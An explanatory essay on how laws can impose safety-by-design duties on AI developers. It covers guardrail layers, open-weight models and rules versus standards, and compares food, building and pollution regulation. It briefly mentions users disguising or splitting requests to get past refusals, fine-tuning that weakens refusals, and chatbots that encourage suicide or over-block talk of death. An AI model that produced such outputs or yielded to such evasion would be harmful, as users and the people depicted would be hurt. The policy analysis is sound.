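# Safety-by-design duties for AI developers: can the law require guardrails without fixing the technology?

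## What is a safety-by-design duty, and why is it hard to write for general-purpose AI?

A safety-by-design duty is a company's legal obligation to build its product in a way that prevents foreseeable harm, before the product reaches users. An AI company under this duty must build its system so that it does not produce certain outputs, such as sexual images of children. Measures that stop an AI system from producing a harmful output, or make one less likely, are called guardrails or safeguards. They range from the choice of training data to a filter on the finished image. The duty is hardest to write for general-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which can do many tasks and have no single intended use.

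The law's older remedies for harmful material are to make a platform remove it once somebody reports it and to punish the person who made it. Both begin after the material exists, when copies may already have spread. In *Safety by Design*, the internet-law scholar Lorna Woods argues that the scale of online services makes it difficult to deal with bad behaviour case by case and after the fact, and that these remedies can only work if design has already reduced the number of cases. She does not think design is enough on its own, since some problems will remain.

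An example of the contrast came early in 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, made sexualised images of real people. *Grok, guardrails, and the cost of 'move fast' AI*, by the child-protection group ICMEC Australia, describes the response as largely reactive: adjustments to safeguards, blocks in some countries, and statements that shifted responsibility to users after the harm had occurred.

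### Where the idea comes from

Safety-by-design duties first applied to physical products. The current text of the EU's General Product Safety Regulation (European Union, 2026) defines a safe product as one that presents no risk, or only the minimum risks compatible with its use, under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". Foreseeable use is wider than intended use, so a chair maker has to consider that people may stand on the chair.

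Machinery law also sets the order in which manufacturers must address hazards. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), whose safety principles Certifico reproduces, a manufacturer must first eliminate hazards through design, or minimise them where elimination is impossible. It must then take protective measures against the remaining risks, and finally inform users about any that are left. A saw manufacturer therefore may not substitute a warning label for a guard, or a guard for a safer design. Woods finds much the same order in the "by design" movements in software, especially privacy by design, whose originator, Ann Cavoukian, wanted privacy built into systems from the start.

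Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, turned "safety by design" into a programme for internet companies. In a submission on AI, eSafety (2024) described its approach as assessing harms and threats, "the active engineering out of misuse" and constant monitoring after deployment. Its Safety by Design principles and self-assessment tools are voluntary. The binding rules are in industry codes and standards, which eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025) explains to companies. These rules already cover generative AI. A service that can generate specified kinds of illegal or sexual material falls into a "high impact" category unless its controls make the risk of such material "immaterial". eSafety regards the consequences of this material as almost always significant, so the risk counts as immaterial only if the service is very unlikely to generate it. A company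 that breaches a standard faces a maximum penalty of A$49.5 million.

Section 1(3) of the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 sets the aim that regulated services be "safe by design", but the Act does not define the phrase. Lord Parkinson, the minister who took the bill through the House of Lords, said the clause accurately summarized duties found elsewhere in the bill and added no new concepts. Woods thinks the phrase also provides a benchmark for judging how well a company performs its other duties, and that it covers both the design process and the resulting product. She also thinks it implies actual testing before launch, rather than only writing down hypothetical risks. But she concedes that the boundary of "safe" is unclear, and that every "by design" principle must be specified further before anyone can apply it.

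UNICEF extended the phrase "safety by design" to AI developers in February 2026. Its *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year, a figure that researchers scaled up from surveys of about 1,000 children per country. UNICEF called on developers to adopt safety by design and "robust guardrails", and on digital companies to prevent the images from circulating instead of merely removing them afterwards, while it asked governments to widen criminal offences.

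A month later Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, cited the UNICEF figures in proposing a legal duty. The government's bill allowed companies to test their models for this kind of misuse without committing an offence. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records her objection that this was "permission, not obligation". Her amendment would have made risk assessment compulsory and required mitigation within 14 days. Lord Clement-Jones, who supported her, pointed out that the bill banned models made specifically to generate child abuse images but did not address general-purpose models that users can manipulate into producing them.

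### Where a guardrail can sit

Most AI products involve at least two parties. The provider, which most US laws call the developer, develops a system or model and puts it on the market. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system someone else made, such as a shop that runs a provider's image generator on its website. Guardrails can be installed at several points between the provider's first choice of data and the shop's customer. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) catalogues many of them.

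The earliest safeguard is to screen the training data. A provider can check images and text with matching tools that recognise known abuse images and with classifiers, which are programs that sort content into permitted and forbidden kinds. A model that was not trained on a kind of image is less likely to produce it, though it may still do so by combining elements of harmless images.

The provider can then train the model to refuse certain requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more probable. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread across the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so an inspector can't open the model and read a list of what it will refuse.

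Checks on requests and outputs operate outside the model. One classifier checks the request before the model runs, another checks the picture before the user receives it, and either can block the exchange. Limits on product features are a blunter measure, in which the provider leaves out a function, such as editing uploaded photographs of people, or opens it to a small group first. With account monitoring, a provider logs use and can spot patterns across many requests, suspend an account, or demand identification from heavy users. When someone reports a gap, the provider can correct the filter or retrain the model.

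How much of this counts as "design" is debatable. Data selection resembles the safer saw, and a filter resembles the guard. Woods doubts that filtering and moderation tools could satisfy a safe-by-design requirement by themselves, since they tend to come late and address one aspect of a problem. That seems a little harsh for an image generator, because a filter that blocks a picture before anyone receives it prevents the harm, even though the model can still make the picture. eSafety wants both, and considers it most effective to intervene in training data, requests and outputs together. Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 experts, who also favoured a broad mix of measures. Between 51% and 84% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that input and output filtering would be effective. These were opinions, and they assumed that companies would carry out the measures well.

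A provider that publishes a model's weights loses control over most of these layers. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of such an "open-weight" model. The provider's data selection and refusal training still affect how the model behaves, because their effects are stored in the weights, but further training can weaken the refusals. When a copy runs on someone else's computer, the provider can't check requests, switch off features or suspend accounts, and the new owner can delete any filter supplied with the download. Nor can the provider reliably recall a bad release. Woods asks whether early generative models released as open source without enough security can ever be retired. The issue has grown quickly. According to UNICEF USA (2026), less than five years ago the models were largely proprietary and took considerable computing power and expertise to use.

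### Why the duty is hard to word

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a fully dressed woman to an image generator and asks for the same picture with her in a bikini.

Whether the result does harm depends on facts outside the request. The woman may be the user herself, a model working for a swimwear shop, or a classmate who knows nothing about it. A machine maker can start from the machine's purpose and work outwards to foreseeable misuse, but an image generator has no single purpose to start from. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) concludes that general-purpose AI makes a poor regulatory target. It argues that rules covering all of a model's uses have to leave out the details that make particular uses dangerous, so they end up broad and shallow, and it favours regulating uses and impacts instead. This argument has less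 force where an output is unacceptable in every ordinary use. A rule against sexual images of children, for example, doesn't depend on what the user intended. But whether the bikini picture is harmful depends almost entirely on the woman's consent, and the photograph doesn't show whether she gave it.

The same request can also get different answers. Generative models choose among possible outputs partly at random, and a setting called temperature turns the randomness up or down (Hacker and Holweg, *The regulation of fine-tuning*). A generator might refuse the bikini request nineteen times and fulfil it on the twentieth. A provider with millions of users will probably violate an absolute ban at some point, however careful it is, but if the statute allows some failures, somebody has to decide how many. Testing is simpler for a system with one task, such as credit scoring, because evaluators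 can set aside cases with known outcomes and test the system on them repeatedly. Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose systems lack the fixed target and bounded set of inputs that make this possible.

Some users deliberately try to get around a refusal. They may disguise the purpose of a request or split it into steps that seem harmless. Machinery makers also plan for misuse, but much of that misuse is careless. With AI, a person who finds a wording that works can share it with others. eSafety accepts that even general-purpose services that clearly ban such material typically carry some risk that perpetrators will get around the safeguards.

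The company that fulfils the request may not be the one that trained the model. A deployer can change a model's behaviour with standing instructions, a different temperature setting, a collection of its own documents or further training on new data (fine-tuning). Hacker and Holweg therefore treat every output as the joint product of the original developer and whoever customised the model. They propose that the developer keep a copy of the base version. If the unmodified model behaves well under standard tests and the modified one makes the bikini picture, the fault probably lies with the modification. This comparison is a sensible way to resolve many disputes, but it is less useful when the modification removed a refusal that the original developer knew was weak, because that change was foreseeable.

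The techniques also change faster than statutes do. A legislator who had seen only generators that work from typed descriptions might have required a list of forbidden words. Such a list would miss "Put her in a bikini", which is dangerous because of the photograph that comes with it. More sophisticated legal wording also becomes outdated. Uuk and colleagues describe refusal training as the use of "state-of-the-art" techniques, and give two methods from 2024 only as examples. If a parliament had instead made one of those methods compulsory, providers would have had to keep using it until the law was amended, even if better ones appeared. Lord Stevenson, who had been heavily involved in the Online Safety Act, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that technology had already overtaken it. The Act was then less than three years old, and peers were still disputing how far it covered stand-alone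 chatbots.

Lawmakers can name a safeguard, or they can prescribe a result, a procedure or a level of care. But the further they move from naming a safeguard, the less a provider can learn from the statute about what to build. The maker of the image generator cannot tell from "safe by design" whether to block all edits of strangers' photographs, and the Australian guidance gives no figure for "very low likelihood". The opposition front bench raised this problem with Kidron's amendment, asking by what objective standard anyone would judge the companies' risk assessments and what would happen if one was superficial. Kidron answered that Parliament always works this way, passing the power first and leaving the guidance to the government and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Australian rules, for example, are technology-neutral, meaning that they require no particular technique. A provider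 who wants to know what eSafety expects of a general-purpose model has to turn to an appendix of the guidance, which names matching tools and classifiers.

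## What can a law prescribe if it does not prescribe the technology?

Lawmakers can choose from four basic kinds of rule, and statutes usually combine them. A prescriptive rule names the measure, such as a particular kind of filter. An outcome-based standard sets the result and leaves the means open. A process duty requires steps such as assessing risk, planning and keeping records. A care standard requires effort that is reasonable, proportionate or adequate in the circumstances.

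### One duty in four forms

Few people would object to a law that forbids chatbots from encouraging suicide. A legislator could write it in any of these ways.

| Form | Possible wording | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | The provider must scan every message for the terms in the schedule and show a crisis-line number whenever one appears. | Whether the scan runs and the number appears |
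| Outcome-based standard | The chatbot must not encourage suicide in more than 1 in 10,000 test conversations with users at risk. | The share of failures in a set of test conversations |
| Process duty | The provider must assess the risk that its chatbot encourages suicide, write a plan to reduce it, carry out the plan and record incidents. | The assessment, the plan, the records, and whether staff follow the plan |
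| Care standard | The provider must take reasonable steps to prevent its chatbot from encouraging suicide. | What the provider did, compared with what it could have done |

The prescriptive rule is the easiest to obey. The provider installs the scan, and an inspector can test it by typing a listed term. But the rule is both what lawyers call under-inclusive, because it misses cases that need regulating, and over-inclusive, because it catches cases that don't. A man may write every evening for a month that his family would be better off without him and never use a listed term. Or he may use one and be shown the crisis line's number while the chatbot goes on agreeing with him. The provider has complied in both cases. Meanwhile, a student who asks about the ending of *Romeo and Juliet* gets the crisis line.

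Under the outcome-based standard, the provider can retrain the model, filter its answers or pass the conversation to a person, so long as failures stay below the limit. But the chatbot could pass a test made of short conversations and still fail in long ones. The provider could also tune the product to the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. The limit also permits some harm. If the chatbot has a million conversations a year with users at risk, a limit of one failure in 10,000 conversations allows a hundred failures a year.

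The process duty requires the provider to think about the problem. It might hire clinicians, read through past conversations and list how they went wrong. The weakness is that the provider assesses its own risk, and may conclude in a long, well-presented report that the risk is low and that a sentence in the terms of service will deal with it.

The care standard covers the man who writes every evening, even though its drafters did not need to foresee his case. The provider has to work out what is reasonable, probably by asking lawyers and watching competitors, and it finds out whether it did enough only when a regulator or court reviews its conduct afterwards. If the whole industry takes few precautions, the standard may come to require few. A provider can also take every reasonable step and still have a chatbot that sometimes encourages suicide.

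The prescriptive rule is the only one that does not need a definition of "encourage". Under the other wordings, someone has to decide whether a chatbot has encouraged the man by telling him it understands why he feels hopeless.

### Settling the content before or after the event

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow treats the choice of wording as a matter of timing and cost. In his terms, lawmakers set the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, while a judge or regulator sets the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. These terms only partly match the ones above. "Reasonable steps" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, but "no more than 1 in 10,000" is a rule, because the legislature has set the figure in advance.

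Rules usually cost more to create, since somebody must do the research first. Standards usually cost more to use, because each person subject to them, and then each adjudicator, has to work out what they require. A rule is therefore cheaper overall when many people face the same question. As an invented example, suppose a regulator would have to spend $5 million on clinical studies and consultation to find out how a chatbot should answer a suicidal user, and that without a rule each provider would spend $200,000 reaching its own view. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 25 providers. If a new kind of chatbot then makes the rule obsolete and the regulator has to repeat the work, the break-even point rises to 50. AI is an awkward case because it changes fast, which favours a standard, but many companies build on other companies' models, which favours a rule.

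Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. A large AI company can pay for advice on what "reasonable steps" means, while a three-person company with a companionship app will probably guess.

He also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, which people often confuse. The scan for listed terms catches the student because it is crude, and a legislature could fix that in advance with an exception for literature, though this would take more drafting. "Reasonable steps" can likewise become very elaborate once courts have applied it a few hundred times. However, Kaplow's comparison assumes that the cost of precautions is public knowledge, which fits AI badly. A provider knows far better than a regulator how much money a safer model would cost and how much usefulness it would lose, and under a care standard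 the provider has a reason to exaggerate both.

### What the government can observe

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, start from what an inspector can find out. They divide a company's activity into planning, acting and output stages. Technology-based regulation, their name for prescriptive rules, intervenes at the acting stage, and performance-based regulation at the output stage. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage, so it is a process duty.

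What a law can usefully prescribe depends on how much companies differ and how easily the government can measure the harmful output. If companies are much alike and their technology is stable, the government can identify a good method and require everyone to use it. If it can cheaply measure the harmful output, or something closely correlated with it, it can set a limit and let companies choose the method. Where companies differ and the output is hard to measure, both approaches become expensive or inaccurate. But companies still know their own operations, so the government can require them to use that knowledge.

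AI easily meets the first half of this description. Conti-Brown, Werbach and Coglianese (2025), in *Strategies for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, identify the "extreme heterogeneity" of AI tools, uses and harms as the fundamental difficulty. Whether AI meets the second half is less certain. An evaluator can send a chatbot ten thousand test messages overnight, and so can test it more extensively than a meat inspector can test a carcass. But the harm occurs in private conversations and depends on who is reading, so the tests measure only a proxy for it.

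Regulating an outcome can fail when the government can't readily check it, as happened in New Zealand. Under its Building Act 1991, the country replaced prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code. The code required "adequate resistance" to water from outside but did not dictate how to build a wall. A builder could follow an officially accepted design or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another design would perform as well. During the 1990s, builders put up many houses with untreated pine frames and plaster-like cladding fixed directly to them, with no drained gap behind it. Water got in and could not dry out, so the frames rotted. In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion. By then, Parliament had passed a new Building Act, in 2004, and officials had written more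 detailed requirements, including drained cavities behind the riskier kinds of wall.

In 2003, the political scientist Peter May called this "the saga of leaky buildings" and put much of the blame on weak accountability, because nobody with the necessary knowledge had to answer for whether a wall would stay dry. The open-ended wording was not the only cause. Official guidance had come to accept untreated timber, so a builder who followed it could also end up with a rotten frame.

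A regulator could approve a chatbot on paper without being able to tell whether it would perform, as the certifiers did with the walls. A wall takes years to rot, but testers may find a chatbot's failure in an afternoon, and a provider that hosts the model can correct it for every user at once. An open-weight model is more like the house, because the provider can't repair the copies that people have downloaded.

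### Making companies plan

Food safety is the best-documented example of a process duty. Inspectors in American meat plants used to look at carcasses and smell them, which does not detect bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore began to require a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A company must list the hazards at each stage, find the points where it can control them, choose a limit for each point, and record whether it stays within those limits. The department does not set the limits. A chatbot provider could draw up a similar plan, with refusal training, standing instructions and the output filter as its control points.

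What a company stands to gain determines whether a law has to make it plan, carry out the plan, or both. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company left alone plans if it expects the gain from carrying out the plan to exceed the cost of planning, and it carries out the plan if doing so turns out to be profitable. Some companies would profit from carrying out a plan but don't expect enough gain to justify making one, and for them a duty to plan is enough. Massachusetts relied on this when it required plants to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of the plants carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Lazer consider the most common case to be a company that would neither plan nor follow through, where the government has to enforce both.

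Requiring companies to fix the dangers they find, but not to look for them, can backfire. In their example, a company sees a 10% chance that a study will reveal a saving of $1 million, so it will pay up to $100,000 for the study. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a $2 million fix that the regulator will enforce, the expected gain of $100,000 becomes an expected loss of $100,000, and the company prefers not to do the study. A chatbot provider that must fix every danger it documents has the same reason not to search its logs for suicidal users. A regulator therefore has to be able to judge whether a company has made a serious search.

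American food regulators struggled to evaluate companies' safety plans. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors permanently stationed in meat plants, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year, and about half the time the production line it had come to inspect wasn't running, so the inspector read the paperwork instead.

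Yet food appears to have become safer. The share of samples with Salmonella fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the kind of meat, and the combined incidence of seven bacterial illnesses dropped by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These before-and-after figures have no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of these declines.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes over time at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some in the fourteen US states that adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s and the rest in states that did not. Plants under the rules had larger falls in the total weight of toxic chemicals released and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Plants report their own releases to the federal inventory she used, so she also examined whether the regulated plants were listing fewer chemicals. *The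 Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which used the dates on which states adopted pollution-prevention programmes, also found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution.

This is the best evidence that a duty to plan can change what companies do, even when the law fixes neither the means nor the result. It is weaker evidence about AI. A plant that uses less of a chemical also buys less of it, so the cuts the law encourages are often in its own interest, whereas a provider that makes its chatbot more cautious may lose users. Factories also report their releases in pounds, and nobody has a comparable unit for bad advice. The states that adopted the rules may also have differed from the others in ways that comparing changes over time does not fully account for.

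Coglianese has since applied the approach to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), which uses "guardrail" to mean a fixed, prescriptive regulation rather than a technical safeguard. Coglianese and Crum consider such regulation unrealistic for AI. They recommend management-based regulation with human oversight, which they compare to a leash that lets the dog move about but protects other people only while somebody holds it firmly. They acknowledge that questions remain about how to implement it. Oversight seems to be the demanding part. Officials at the two largest meat-inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans they were responsible for.

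A process duty can also include numerical limits. The Department of Agriculture added limits on Salmonella and E. coli to its planning rules. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the Salmonella limits exceeded the department's powers, because they partly measured contamination that was on the meat before it reached the plant. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model could make a similar complaint about a limit on harmful answers.

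### Why broad principles need trust

In the 2000s the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, moved towards "principles-based regulation", which relies more on general requirements, such as treating customers fairly, than on detailed rules. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, accepts the usual arguments that principles last longer in a changing market and make "creative compliance" harder. By this she means complying with a rule's form while avoiding its substance, as the provider does when it shows a crisis number above an encouraging answer.

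But she finds that each advantage can turn into its opposite. A manager may clearly understand from a principle what the law is for, while the manager's lawyer can't say what it requires. Stating a rule's purpose can help the regulator and the company communicate, or it can hinder them. Companies are free to innovate, but if they don't know what the regulator will accept, they may become very cautious. A chatbot provider might block every conversation about death, including those with people who have just lost a parent. Regulators can also become timid, especially when tough enforcement has little political support.

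The approach also depends heavily on a company's compliance department, which Black describes as often the least developed part of a financial firm's controls. Broad principles give a strong department more influence but overwhelm a weak one. Principles are meant to encourage an ethical culture, yet they also require a company to decide which risks deserve its attention, and that calculation can stifle the culture. Her last paradox is that principles can build trust between regulator and company but hardly work unless some trust already exists.

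Black was writing just after the run on the bank Northern Rock, for which a parliamentary committee severely criticised the Financial Services Authority. Two years later, in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, Black (2010) wrote that the reputation of principles-based regulation had taken "a severe battering" in the financial crisis, though detailed rules had not done much better. Her earlier article recommends a tiered system, with detailed rules under the principles where companies need them and the principles still available to catch those who exploit gaps in the rules. The Financial Services Authority never relied on principles alone, and its handbook still ran to several thousand pages.

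Her findings carry over to AI with one large reservation, which she herself makes about other countries. The Financial Services Authority had extensive enforcement powers and courts played a minor part, whereas courts in the United States are heavily involved through prosecutions and class actions. An American AI developer can't rely on good relations with a regulator to settle what "reasonable steps" means, because a jury may disagree.

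### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose that lawmakers start with principles for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. One example is that developers must reduce risks "to an acceptable level". They recommend that regulators and independent third parties closely monitor compliance, and that governments urgently hire people who can do so. The requirements should then become more specific as good practice emerges.

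The proposal depends on this close supervision. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Some requirements would also be more detailed than others. According to the proposal, a law can already list the categories of information that developers must report about their models, but duties to screen training data should stay abstract for now, because nobody yet understands all the ways a dataset can be dangerous.

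They state the assumptions behind this and say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of them is doubtful. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and that safety practices are immature. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices, but have commercial incentives that differ from the public interest. Regulators are assumed to lack expertise and information, but to find it easier to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. The last assumption is that frontier developers are rich enough to tolerate legal uncertainty. A rules-heavy approach might suit a world in which adequate safeguards already existed and lawmakers could describe them, others such as universities could innovate about as well as the companies, and legal certainty was a key policy aim. They don't think all of these conditions hold yet.

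American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from specific requirements towards principles, starting in the 1990s. The requirements had proved burdensome and did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Schuett and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise. Nuclear technology came out of the military, so the first regulators knew more about it than the industry did, an advantage AI regulators don't have.

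Two of their assumptions seem weaker than the others. They admit that poor incentives could support either approach, because companies that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. They rely on close oversight to stop companies from misinterpreting principles, which depends on the claim that judging a company's practices is easier than prescribing them. That claim sounds plausible, but the meat inspectors had this same task and could not judge the plans they were given, and a safety case for a frontier model is much harder to assess than a hazard analysis for minced beef.

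Coglianese and Crum agreed with them about prescriptive rules a year later. Schuett and colleagues use "principle-based" broadly, and note that some scholars treat management-based and outcome-based regulation as much the same. They differ for an inspector, who can at least ask for the plan under a management-based law, whereas a bare principle such as "AI systems should be safe and secure" obliges nobody to write one. Wang and colleagues argued in 2026 that rules for all of a model's uses end up broad and shallow, which also applies more to a bare principle than to a duty to plan for a named harm such as suicide.

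The assumption that developers can bear uncertainty applies to only a handful of companies, and the paper proposes a lighter regime for the rest. The three-person company with the companionship app would fall under that regime, although its users may include the man who writes every evening. For that company, a short list of required measures might be kinder and more effective than a principle, provided that somebody keeps the list up to date. The frontier developer whose model it uses could meanwhile be required to provide evidence of how the model behaves after a month of daily messages like his.

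## Can a statute refer to safeguards without naming them, and does such wording stay neutral?

Lawmakers can refer to a safeguard without naming it by requiring whatever current technology allows, deriving a limit from the results of known techniques, or listing the qualities that any acceptable technique must have. Such wording doesn't always leave companies a real choice, because only one existing technique may fit it.

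### Whatever technology allows

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, ties its marking rule to current technology. Article 50(2), reproduced in the European Union's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them as artificial. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost, and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A legislature could use the same wording in a safety-by-design duty, though the marking rule is not quite one itself, because a mark doesn't stop anyone from making a harmful picture.

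"Technically feasible" limits the duty, since a provider need not do what nobody can do. "State of the art" raises the required standard as technology improves, so a watermark that satisfies the law in 2026 may fall short in 2028 even if the law's wording stays the same.

Neither phrase settles whose technology counts. In its 1978 decision on a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Constitutional Court distinguished three standards. The "generally accepted rules of technology" follow what most practitioners do. The "state of the art" follows the most advanced technical development, even if most practitioners have not adopted it. The "state of science and technology" follows the latest research, and a plant gets no licence if nobody can yet build the safeguards that research shows are necessary. The AI Act's phrase seems to fall somewhere between the first and the second. If one laboratory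 has published a better watermark and no competitor uses it, a provider can't tell from Article 50(2) whether it must adopt that watermark.

Other documents supply the detail. The European Commission's guidelines list watermarks as one technique among several and don't prescribe a combination, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *EU AI Act* (2026). A code of practice published in June 2026 is much more specific. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains that the code is based on the finding that no single technique currently meets all four requirements. Digitally signed metadata, a record attached to the file, is easy for different programs to read but also easy to strip out. A watermark embedded in the picture is harder to remove, but people need the right detector to find it, so companies that sign the code must normally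 use both. One layer is enough for free-form text, which can't carry metadata, and for some closed physical products. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that the code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, from watermarking.

The Commission's AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. So the statute can stay the same while the AI Office replaces the two layers with something better. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission (2026)). *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina (2026)) notes that a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way and may face closer scrutiny.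 Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance either, according to DLA Piper.

### A limit taken from known techniques

The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2010), as amended in 2024, takes a more elaborate approach to pollution. It requires large industrial plants to apply the "best available techniques", but requires authorities to set emission limits "without prescribing the use of any technique or specific technology". The steps for applying the directive reconcile these two requirements.

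The Commission collects data from governments, industry and environmental groups on how well existing techniques perform. It then adopts conclusions that describe the best ones and give the range of emissions that plants achieve with them. A local authority uses this range to set a limit in each plant's permit and must choose the strictest limit the plant can achieve. The operator may choose how to meet the limit.

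Suppose, with invented figures, that cement works with the best dust filters emit between 2 and 5 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of air. The authority finds that a particular works could achieve 3 and sets that as the limit in its permit. The filters that the Commission studied serve only to show that the limit is realistic, so the works can meet it with one of them or with a method the Commission has never heard of.

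The directive also defines its terms more precisely than the AI Act does. A technique is "available" if companies could use it on an industrial scale under economically and technically viable conditions, and if the operator can reasonably get access to it. A method used only outside Europe can count. A promising laboratory method doesn't, though the Commission's documents describe such methods separately as "emerging techniques". If the plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost of meeting the range disproportionate to the environmental benefit, the authority may set a looser limit, but it must give its reasons in writing and review the exception at least every four years.

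The timetable is too slow for AI. The Commission aims to review each document every eight years, and authorities then have four years to reconsider permits and bring plants into line. If a technique becomes available just after a review, twelve years could pass before every plant has to match it. Twelve years ago, there were no general-purpose chatbots of the present kind. An AI regulator could use the same procedure with a much shorter cycle, but some other parts of the directive would be harder to copy. Under the directive, emissions are measured where they leave the plant, and a downloaded model has no such point. Officials also protect trade secrets by anonymising companies' data before sharing it more widely. This works for hundreds of cement plants, but there are only half a dozen leading AI developers, so people could easily guess whose data it was.

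The method of requiring safeguards without naming them has lasted, even as chimney filters have changed a good deal. The recitals of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/61/EC* (1996), an earlier version of its industrial emissions law, already called for limits based on the best available techniques without prescribing a particular one.

### A list of qualities

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act requires some services to check users' ages, for example before showing them pornography. The check must be "highly effective at correctly determining whether or not a particular user is a child". Parliament did not say whether the service should inspect a passport, estimate age from a photograph of the user's face or ask a bank.

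In guidance published in January 2025, Ofcom set four criteria for a "highly effective" method. It must be technically accurate, meaning that it gets ages right in tests, and robust, meaning that it also works in real conditions, including when users try to fool it. It must also be reliable, with consistent results based on sound evidence, and fair, avoiding or minimising bias such as worse estimates for people with darker skin. Ofcom gives a non-exhaustive list of methods that could qualify, including photo-ID matching and facial age estimation, and rules out others, such as having users tick a box that says "I am over 18".

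In July 2025, when the checks became compulsory for many services, one facial age check proved not to be robust. People could get past it by holding up the face of a video-game character. The legislature did not need to amend the statute, because the wording that had allowed the check now required somebody to fix it.

Ofcom did not set a minimum percentage for any of the criteria, though it left open the possibility of adding minimums once testing methods improve. A company therefore doesn't know how well it must perform on each criterion. It also has to balance the criteria against each other. For example, a facial check can let fewer children through by rejecting everyone who looks younger than 25, but many adults then have to prove their age another way, such as with a passport.

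The criteria would transfer quite well to an image generator's guardrails. An accurate filter would recognise forbidden pictures in a test set, and a robust one would still do so when a user disguised the request. A reliable generator would refuse the same forbidden request every time. A fair filter would not block ordinary photographs of some groups of people more often than those of others. Ofcom could revise the guidance after consultation, without a new Act.

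"Highly effective" and "technically feasible" differ most when no good technique exists. A provider that does the best it can has complied with the feasibility wording, but under the effectiveness wording it may have to withdraw the service if it can't find an effective check, as with the unlicensed reactor. A legislature writing a safety-by-design duty therefore has to decide whether the company or the people it may harm bear the consequences when the technology isn't good enough. Feasibility clauses tend to favour the company, without much discussion of that choice.

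### Neutral about what?

People who call such wording "technology-neutral" mean different things. In a 2006 essay on whether the regulation of information technology should be neutral, the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops distinguished some of them. A law can be neutral because it regulates the effects of technology instead of the technology itself, or because it doesn't discriminate between technologies with the same effects. Neutrality can also be a drafting technique that helps a statute last. A law may be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a ban on all image generators would last a long time but would discriminate against that technology.

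Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) use a similar division in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for a Brussels think tank that had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft. Their third meaning is that the state should not pick winners or steer innovation. They argue that in practice all the meanings lead to much the same advice, which is to define things by function, specify outcomes, keep the statute general and let an independent regulator deal with the details.

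Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, is less convinced that a law can both last and leave innovation alone, because the first aim requires covering new technologies and the second requires covering fewer of them. Ojanen examined nine documents from the debate over the AI Act, in which industry and civil-society groups could both claim to be defending neutrality. Industry groups mostly used the term to mean leaving innovation alone, while civil-society groups were more concerned that the law should keep protecting people as AI changed.

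The American copyright scholar Brad Greenberg argued in the *Minnesota Law Review* in 2015 that neutral wording can defeat its own purpose. Legislators write broad terms with existing technologies in mind, and courts then have to apply those terms to inventions that differ in ways nobody considered. American copyright law didn't mention antennas, for example, but it influenced how the television service Aereo built them. One big antenna would have been the obvious design, but the law restricted performances "to the public", so Aereo gave each subscriber a separate tiny antenna and argued that it was making thousands of private transmissions. The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo in 2014, largely because the service looked so much like cable television.

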